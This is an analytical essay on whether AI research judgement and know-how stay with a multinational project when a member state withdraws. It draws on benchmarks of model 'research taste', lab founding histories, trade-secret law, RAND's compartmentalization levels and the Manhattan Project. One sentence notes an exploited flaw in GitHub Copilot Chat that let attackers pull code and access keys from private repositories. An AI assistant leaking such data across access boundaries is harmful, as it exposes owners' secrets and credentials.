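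The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can learn the answers, but they published an unused example. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about five billion in raw web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts good text in all nine languages. Basque and Zulu have far less text than the others, so part of the problem is deciding how often to repeat the text in those two languages.

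They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same budget and the same AI programmer, and without AI help in designing experiments or reading the results. Jaffe and Sherburn then took the best human attempt on each task as their standard and calculated

multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

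for reaching the same score. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. They describe a model with a multiplier of 2 as having twice the expert's taste.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average Opus 5.5 trial cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human one, including the expert's salary. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

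Taste rose with general ability in these models, but not at a steady rate. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many tests. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points, so a model's general test scores are an unreliable guide to its taste.

The experts were still better at recognising noise. In the best human attempts, they measured how much the score varied between identical training runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment with different random seeds. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned a bad idea halfway through, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

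Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found no components that were not already in the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either. Of these, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components, and 8% changed the structure of one.

The tasks are much tidier than a laboratory's real work because each has a fast, reliable score. On four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when Jaffe and Sherburn stopped showing it the score or telling it how they calculated it. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been given both. Each model is compared with the best human attempt, so the multiplier doesn't measure how much the experts differed from one another and can't confirm or refute the factor of 3.25.

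Jaffe and Sherburn put their own rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's model in place of Kokotajlo's estimate, and the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. The size of the change shows how much such forecasts depend on a quantity that people had previously only guessed.

### Choosing the problem

Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem in advance, but a laboratory also has to choose its problems. Nobody has a good way to score that choice, because the results may take years and nobody sees what the rejected projects would have produced.

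Some tests use the opinion of other scientists instead. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they collect citations and checks whether models can predict the ranking. Citations are easy to count, but a paper can collect them because its topic is fashionable or its software useful. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research proposals from six AI models with what human researchers in the same area later did. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding general directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued.

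These results need not conflict with Opus 5.5's lead over the experts, because the tasks are different. A model may be very good at improving a score and still propose unpromising projects. The comparison in *IdeaTaste* also assumes that the human community chose well, so a model would lose marks for correctly avoiding a popular dead end.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* had eight models choose the next step for a piece of research from a list. Some of their choices changed with the order of the options, but the models also consistently preferred certain directions that the researchers had not recommended. In *rTaste*, models proposed five inexpensive experiments each. About three of the five met the standard for the four larger models, and about one for the two smaller models. Three other language models judged the proposals, so the scores may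 partly reflect the kinds of proposals AI models tend to rate highly.

### Anthropic and Mistral

If taste belongs to people, a group that leaves one laboratory should be able to build good models at another. The best-known case is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company in early 2021. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led OpenAI's research on how models improve with size. By December 2021 Anthropic had published research on a model with 52 billion weights. It trained a first version of Claude in 2022 but kept it for research, and began selling Claude in March 2023, about 26 months after the company started.

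Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found the French company Mistral in April 2023. Five months later it released Mistral 7B, which beat a Meta model almost twice its size in Mistral's own tests. In December 2023 it released Mixtral, which matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most measures, also in Mistral's tests. GPT-3.5 was by then about a year old and no longer OpenAI's best model.

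Both groups had worked on the kind of model they went on to build, and both succeeded at new companies without their old employers' computers. But they also had advantages besides taste. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and Mistral €105 million in June 2023, before either had a product. Published methods helped too, since OpenAI had already described GPT-3 and its research on scale in public papers, and Mensch, Lample and Lacroix had co-written some widely used papers. Competitors could read the same papers, so the founders' edge was presumably knowing which published methods to combine, practical skill, or knowledge of data that the papers had left out, but we can't determine which from the times alone.

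The founders' times also overlap with those of DeepMind and DeepSeek, which caught up with OpenAI apparently without hiring a team from it. But DeepMind and DeepSeek already had working laboratories, while the founders first had to hire staff and find computers, so the founders' times are more impressive than they look. A fair test of how much their experience helped would need new companies with similar funding and less experienced founders, and investors have funded few of those.

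The record also overrepresents successes. Experienced founders with plenty of money can still fail to produce a competitive model. Adept, an American company founded in 2022, had a former OpenAI vice-president as chief executive and two inventors of the transformer among its founders. It never became a leading developer of models, and in 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and several colleagues.

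### The moves of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since moved between laboratories so often that it is hard to credit a model to any one team. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes several moves from 2026. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded with Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, and reportedly returned to OpenAI. She was its fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Google lost Noam Shazeer, another inventor of the transformer, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, to Anthropic.

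Meta spent heavily in 2025 to recruit researchers for a new superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang, and several soon left. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after forming. This timeline is weak evidence about the recruits' taste, since Meta already had data centres, software and many experienced staff.

The sums companies pay suggest that they think individual researchers matter a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salary differences as one reason to believe that research taste varies widely. But an employer may also pay to attract the recruit's colleagues, impress investors or keep a famous name away from a competitor, so pay may overstate how much the employer values the researcher's judgement.

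Axios also reports that leading researchers care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, as well as money. A withdrawing state may have trouble offering these. Some of the 40 might accept jobs at American or Chinese companies instead of going home, especially those whose taste was most in demand. Neither the joint project nor the state that had paid for their training would then have their skill.

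When a researcher leaves, the project also loses more than that person's own work. Axios points out that research programmes depend on trust and on teams that work together over long periods, so frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle other staff. The remaining staff would have to relearn whose predictions to trust, which normally takes a few years of watching colleagues be right and wrong.

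### Skill and the law

The project could try to use trade-secret law to protect its staff's know-how. The law covers information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The project's filtering rules and unpublished test results could qualify. A researcher's general skill, training and experience usually do not, and she can use them in her next job.

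American and European law both reflect this principle. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of the information she knows. Employers can't use the European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive to limit employees' use of experience and skills they acquired honestly in the normal course of their work. Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates the distinction between skill and confidential information. According to Axios, more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. An employer has to point to information like that because it can't claim its former employees' skills.

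The line between trade secrets and general skill is hard to draw in AI research. American law can protect knowledge of what failed, so a list of the project's unsuccessful stabilising methods might be a trade secret. A researcher's sense that such methods seldom work came from the same experiments, but a court would probably treat it as part of her general skill. When she tells new colleagues not to bother with such a method, she may be using both, and she may not know which one prompted the advice.

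Courts have occasionally gone further and temporarily kept people out of new jobs. In 1995 an American appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager from starting a job at a competitor for some months, reasoning that he would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's plans. Courts in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, have rejected that reasoning. Even where a court accepts it, such an order delays the use of particular information and does not give the former employer the person's judgement.

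A joint project could add non-compete clauses to its contracts, banning staff from rival work for a year or two after they leave. But like a court order, these clauses would bind a researcher who had returned home only if her own state enforced them.

### What Claude leads at Anthropic

The project's judgement has so far belonged to its people, but laboratories now delegate a growing part of it to AI systems, which stay when the people leave. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated its work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person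 supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction, but none was at AL5.

The 26% does not measure how much judgement Claude supplies. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a model has become worse at arithmetic, and Claude might plan the tests, run them and report the cause. That would seem to fit AL4, even though the researcher decided that arithmetic was worth the computing time.

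Anthropic also produced the rating itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, an American research centre on technology and security, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these disclosures, because Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

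OpenAI's figures show people doing more of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The figure excludes tasks that failed despite human help.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies that provide evidence beyond the companies' own records. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers, so they couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail at open-ended research, and the reviewers may have preferred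 their own approach. Still, the results suggest that engineering skill alone does not produce research that experts accept.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment on judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed other Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's answer better than the human's 51% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments where the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the figures show progress between models but don't show that Claude usually chooses better than the staff.

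In the other experiment, agents tried to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the possible improvement in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined working time, which is about ten times the researchers' total if each worked a 40-hour week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

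Anthropic says humans have the advantage in taste for now, including in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. But it also argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI systems that cannot yet choose good problems could still supply most of the judgement a laboratory needs, and a departing researcher's taste would be worth less each year. The argument is weaker for a project trying a new approach, where the most valuable decision may be what to attempt.

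### Losing the systems

A team that leaves the joint project loses access to the AI systems that helped its members choose experiments. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders mention early use of the newest models as a separate advantage of working at a leading company, and their estimate of 2.5 months does not include it. The team would also lose whatever the project had built around its models, such as records of past experiments that an agent can search before it proposes a new one.

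In *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, Crimmins expects this to become a general problem for people who change jobs. He argues that AI agents learn how an employee orders questions and handles uncertainty, then stay with the employer when she leaves. She keeps her expertise but may have to rebuild years of supporting tools. The article is an opinion piece about office work and contains no measurements. For the 40 researchers, the loss would depend on how far they had let the project's agents plan experiments for them. A researcher who had approved an agent's suggestions for two years might also have had less practice in choosing experiments than her job title implied.

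The project might keep some of the judgement of people who leave. Teece argues in *AI is Raising the Stakes on Intellectual Capital and IP Rights* that companies can use AI to observe how experts make decisions and turn their tacit knowledge into an asset the company owns and can protect as a trade secret. He also warns that merely monitoring people may capture only the surface of their expertise. He leaves open who should own the result when employees developed their skills elsewhere, and how to balance the company's ownership with employees' right to use their general skills.

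In a joint project, every state would have a claim like this, since each had sent experts whose decisions trained the shared system. A model trained on a record of 10,000 experiments, with the reasons for each and the results, could learn much of what the researchers learned from running them, but the record would omit ideas they dismissed without writing anything down. A system trained on every team's records would also let staff learn about work outside their own compartment.

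### What public models give back

Researchers who left the project could replace part of what they lost by buying access to commercial models. Jaffe and Sherburn tested commercially available models, and the best of them outdid human experts at choosing experiments on a fixed problem. A returning team could therefore get help with the sort of choice its members had learned to make in the project. The models would have no information about the project's private results, but the researchers could describe the ones they remembered.

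Foreign companies might refuse to sell the withdrawing state access to their models, or their governments might forbid it. The team could then run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own chips, but these are less capable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares ratings from the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. A small gap in these ratings could hide a larger one in research taste, which the votes don't directly measure.

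If open models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, and the multiplier doubles every three months, the best of them would have a multiplier of about 2.3 / 2^(4/3), or 0.9, slightly below the best human expert. The margin of error on the doubling time gives a range of about 0.45 to 1.3. This rough calculation assumes that open models are as far behind in taste as in general ability, which nobody has shown.

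A team can also pay for a model to reason more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and total cost rose by 53%, though the margin of error for the multiplier included no gain. In those runs the model often wrote down the result it expected and what would make it stop an experiment early, as a careful researcher might. A returning team with few chips could use models this way to choose its experiments more carefully, if it could afford the extra reasoning.

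## What compartmentalization can keep from a departing team

A returning team can tell a commercial AI model only the private results its members learned in the joint project. Compartmentalization can limit what they learn, but it can't erase what they have already learned.

If the project lets everyone read everything for two years before setting up compartments, they protect only later discoveries. To protect earlier discoveries too, the members would have to draw the boundaries at the start, when they probably trust each other most and can't yet tell which discoveries will be valuable.

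Closing a compartment to people who already know its contents still has some effect, because their knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the founding treaty requires a state to give a year's notice before withdrawing, and the project moves that state's staff to published research for the year. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the methods the staff remember will need about 2.8 times as much computing power as the newest ones by the time they leave. A state could avoid this by withdrawing without notice.

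### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the most detailed account of how an AI developer could divide up its know-how. Their main evidence comes from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed separately. They judged which methods of theft each kind of attacker could use and which defences would work. Four of the 20 were security engineers and four were security leaders, but only one specialised in AI research and one in AI safety. So the results are better evidence of which defences would stop theft than of which ones researchers would tolerate.

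RAND's five levels correspond to increasingly strong attackers. Level 1 should stop an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000. Level 5 might stop a leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. Level 3 is the first designed to stop insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. A withdrawing state would have dozens of insiders and possibly an intelligence service.

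Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights are small enough to pass on in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. The RAND researchers therefore propose dividing know-how into compartments, with each developer choosing its own boundaries. For example, one developer might separate new model designs from methods of processing training data, while another might separate research prototypes from the systems its customers use.

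To show how the levels differ, they follow one request through all of them. Dr. Chen, a data researcher at an invented company, wants to know how the efficiency of a new training recipe depends on the data. Her team is deciding which data to prepare next. The recipe belongs to another team and greatly reduces the computing power needed for training. At a company with no separation and careless habits, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

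| Level | How the company separates knowledge | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has no compartments, only secure log-ins and encrypted, logged messages | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who provides a summary |
| 3 | Compartments have code names, lists of authorised people and their own confidentiality agreements | A member of the other compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert |
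| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and software tracks copies of sensitive files | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her |
| 5 | Compartments occupy separate buildings, and nobody works in two of the most sensitive ones | She doesn't know whom to ask, so an office passes on her request, a security officer checks the summary and two people deliver it on a portable drive |

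Suppose Dr. Chen's state withdraws. At level 1, she goes home with as much of the recipe as she could absorb. At level 2, she remembers a summary, and at levels 3 to 5 she gets much the same summary by slower and safer routes. The step from level 1 to level 2 therefore makes the most difference to what she remembers, and the RAND researchers expect level 2 to add little burden.

The stricter levels matter more when people break the rules. Level 2 depends on managers' judgement, and a helpful team leader might send the whole recipe to save time. A government planning to withdraw might ask its staff to collect as much as they can first. From level 3 upwards, the company would log every transfer between compartments, and someone who requested material from many of them would trigger an alert. Level 5 also stops Dr. Chen from finding out who works on the recipe, so she can't ask them about it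 over lunch or give their names to a recruiter in her home country.

Even so, the summary would tell her government that such a recipe exists and is worth looking for.

### Former employees and AI assistants

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of obtaining insights without permission, 38 of them from an earlier RAND report on model weights. One of the six they added is through former employees, a route their experts thought even the weakest attackers could use. Former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret.

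The RAND researchers recommend confidentiality agreements, checks when people leave and clear warnings about the consequences of sharing. These measures would do little to deter researchers whose own government wanted them to share everything, but limiting what they learn doesn't depend on their cooperation.

The project's own AI tools can undermine that limit. A coding assistant that can search all of the project's code may show an engineer lines from a compartment they aren't allowed to open. Outsiders can exploit assistants too. In 2025 security researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and access keys from private repositories.

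At level 4, a developer would ban assistants that send sensitive data to outside companies. A joint project could run its own assistants, one for each compartment, but it would lose part of the benefit. An assistant that could search every team's experiments might find that one team had already solved another's problem.

### Clearance in a project with several states

At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict certain insights to people cleared by a single state and rule out routine sharing with foreign governments or staff. A multinational project can't adopt that rule unchanged, because it would shut out every member but one.

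Agreeing on a common vetting procedure instead would not stop a member state from recalling its researchers. Vetting is meant to identify people who might secretly work for another state, but in a joint project every researcher openly comes from a member state. A researcher could pass every check, work honestly for three years and go home when her government asked her to.

Some level 4 rules would also need changes, including those on approval for foreign travel, reports on relationships that could expose staff to pressure, and monitoring for unusual meetings. Many of a joint project's staff would cross a border whenever they visited family, and some would have to report to their governments as part of the job.

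The members could also assign each sensitive compartment to one state and staff it only with that state's cleared citizens. No other state could then leave with the compartment's know-how. The state that ran it still could, and the remaining members would inherit files that none of them had worked on.

### Forty people can pool what they know

A spy in one compartment can reveal only that compartment's information. The RAND researchers count this as a main benefit of strict separation, because an attacker has to recruit someone in each compartment. But when a whole national team leaves, its members can go home and combine what they learned in their separate compartments.

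In the hypothetical withdrawal, 40 of the 400 staff leave, which is a share s of 0.1. If the leavers are a random selection, each person has a 1 − s chance of staying. The chance that all m members of a compartment stay is about (1 − s)^m, so the chance that it loses at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)^m

If each person independently has a 10% chance of leaving, the chance that at least one member of a compartment leaves is about 88% for a compartment of 20 and about 41% for a compartment of five. If exactly 40 of 400 people leave, chosen at random, these figures are less than one percentage point higher. A secret that only one person knows still has a 10% chance of leaving with that person.

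If the project divided all its staff into 20 compartments of 20, the departing team would include someone from about 18 of them, whereas a single leaver would know only one. The team would have less than a one in ten chance of covering all 20, but the project would have no control over which compartments it missed.

One person may not be enough to rebuild a compartment's work, because some skills require several people who have worked together, and two people can correct each other's memories. The table therefore also gives the chance that at least two of the leavers have worked in a given compartment.

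| Arrangement | At least one leaver | At least two leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments of five | 41% | 8% |
| Compartments of 20 | 88% | 61% |
| Compartments of 20, everyone having worked in two | 99% | 92% |
| Compartments of 20, the state's staff barred from four of them (chance for the other 16) | 93% | 73% |

Small compartments protect much better against a pair leaving than against one person leaving. They could therefore be useful for protecting skills that depend on cooperation, but much less so for a trick that can be explained in a sentence. Moving staff between compartments over the years quickly undoes the benefit, which may be why level 5 includes cooling-off periods before such transfers.

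The formula treats the leavers as a random selection, but a state's researchers might cluster by specialty. If all 40 worked in two compartments, their state would gain two complete groups and little else, and the project would lose both. A government that planned ahead could instead place two people in each of the 20 compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe hostile states training their own agents to win sensitive jobs. A member of a joint project might place its people openly if it could choose whom to send and which posts they applied for.

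The calculation also assumes that everyone in a compartment knows all of its work and nothing about the work of other compartments. The first assumption overstates what the departing team takes home, since someone who joined a compartment last month knows little of its work. The second understates it, because people learn about other teams' work from summaries, meetings and friends.

Barring a state's staff from a compartment reduces the chance that they know something about it to zero, apart from leaks. If the project barred the 40 from four of the 20 compartments, they would all work in the other 16, where their share of the 320 people would rise to 12.5%. They would know something about roughly 15 compartments instead of 18. The reduction is modest, but the project would have chosen which four to protect.

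The members may not know which state will withdraw. With ten states of 40 staff each, they could close each of the 20 compartments to one state, so that every state was shut out of two. A state that withdrew alone would then have two gaps in its knowledge, both chosen by the project. If two states left together, however, they could fill each other's gaps, because they would have been shut out of different compartments.

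### Free discussion at Los Alamos

General Groves strictly compartmentalized most of the American wartime bomb project. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, explains that Groves thought the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many components. Someone who saw the project that way could expect a uranium plant to run well even if its workers did not know what the uranium was for.

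Los Alamos had less internal compartmentalization. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that Groves first planned to put its scientists in uniform, but dropped the plan when many of the people Oppenheimer was recruiting objected. Oppenheimer accepted tight controls on contact with the outside in return for free discussion inside. By June 1943, staff could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, and the laboratory did not regulate conversation.

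The laboratory also held a weekly technical colloquium. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the whole project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

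This openness helped Soviet intelligence. Besides Fuchs, the physicist Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, also spied for the Soviet Union, without knowing about Fuchs. Hall's information supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs had passed on. Compartments might have narrowed what each could report, but Fuchs would still have known about the bomb core he was helping to design.

The British mission, which had nobody in the plutonium metallurgy groups, is closer to a departing national team. Its members may have heard about that work at the colloquium, but they still had to learn to do it at home after the war. This one case suggests that a project can keep a hands-on skill from a state by not assigning that state's staff to the work, even if they hear about the results. A compact insight is harder to protect, because a scientist could give it away in one sentence at a colloquium.

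### What secrecy costs

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley spent more than a decade studying biological weapons programmes as organisations, partly by interviewing people who had worked in them. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), reviewing her book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, report her finding that secrecy, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led staff in the Soviet programme to concentrate on following the "correct" procedures, and even to fake results.

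A similar problem could arise in a joint AI project. If other teams see only approved summaries of a compartment's experiments, they can't notice that a result looks too good or that someone made a mistake in the comparison. The chance that an error goes uncorrected would depend on how many people inside the compartment were able and willing to challenge it.

Secrecy was only one of several causes in the Soviet case, and the programme still operated on a very large scale. The American programme had different problems, including poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and a low priority. Both countries suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams, and a project that puts its compartments in separate buildings could have the same trouble. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, adds that hiding an entire programme restricts the spread of knowledge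 even further. A joint AI project would not have to hide its existence, so secrecy would probably hamper it less than it hampered a covert programme.

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted the orders together at the end of the war. Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the orders restricted commercial use of the inventions and hindered later invention that built on them. Companies that received orders also shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. However, the orders did seem to keep sensitive technology out of public view.

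ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 were cited in later patents 15% more often than secret patents filed in 1940. The 1945 applications were secret for months and the 1940 ones for up to five years, so longer secrecy may have reduced later use. But the difference is fairly small, and the inventions may have differed in other ways.

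Patent secrecy hid inventions from other companies, whereas compartments hide them from colleagues, so the effects may differ in size. The lasting shift away from secret fields may be more relevant to a joint project, because its best researchers might avoid a compartment whose results they could never publish or discuss with friends. That would leave weaker staff to do the project's most valuable work.

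### Current practice at AI laboratories

Outsiders have little reliable evidence about how AI laboratories divide their secrets. In the story of Dr. Chen, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues label level 1, which has no compartments, "current best practice". They describe level 2's need-to-know sharing as a departure from the open culture of many organisations, but also suggest that most leading developers may already have the measures of levels 1 and 2. These statements could both be true if laboratories have adopted level 2's rules on encryption, devices and training but still let researchers read widely.

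In their legal advice to companies, Counihan and colleagues recommend limiting employees' access to what their roles require and monitoring valuable employees more closely if they sell shares, go to interviews or hint that they may resign. These warning signs would be of little use to a joint project, because its researchers might be happy in their jobs until the day their government withdrew.

Pressure for outside oversight may widen access. Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees' would add people who can see across teams. The members of a joint project would probably want inspectors of their own, who could also leave with what they had learned.

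### How strict the rules should be

The experts at the RAND workshop agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized, but they disagreed about whether the protection from the strictest measures was worth the serious drawbacks in a particular organisation. Neither side generally denied the threat or the drawbacks.

Supporters of strict separation can point out that nothing else protects an insight that fits in one sentence. Gaps in a departing team's knowledge also slow it down, as happened to the British with plutonium and apparently to the Chinese team with ASML's mirrors. Compartments also hinder spies and hackers throughout the project, even if no member withdraws.

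Opponents can reply that separation slows the project down from the first day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes the level 5 ban on working in two sensitive compartments particularly difficult. Writing summaries would also take staff time. If each of the 400 staff asked for one a week, and each summary took four hours to write and check, the work would occupy 40 people full-time, as many as are on the departing team.

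In an invented example, separation slows research by a fifth, so after two years the project is about five months behind where it could have been, whether or not anyone leaves. The rules would delay a departing team by nine months, but the chance of a withdrawal is 20%, so the expected delay is less than two months. With a much higher chance of withdrawal, or a smaller loss of speed, separation would come out ahead. The example also leaves out protection against theft, which might be worth more than protection against withdrawal.

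The members' interests would also differ. A state that provided most of the money and chips might accept slower research to protect its investment, while a smaller state that had joined mainly to train its researchers might see strict compartments as a reason to withdraw.

Separating a few things disrupts a project much less than separating everything. The RAND researchers suggest tighter boundaries for techniques that work on many kinds of model or stay valuable for a long time. Secrets that few people need for their work are also the least disruptive to keep. A stabilising method that five people use could stay among them with little effect on the other 395, but a mixture of training data that half the project works with every day could not be kept to such a small group.
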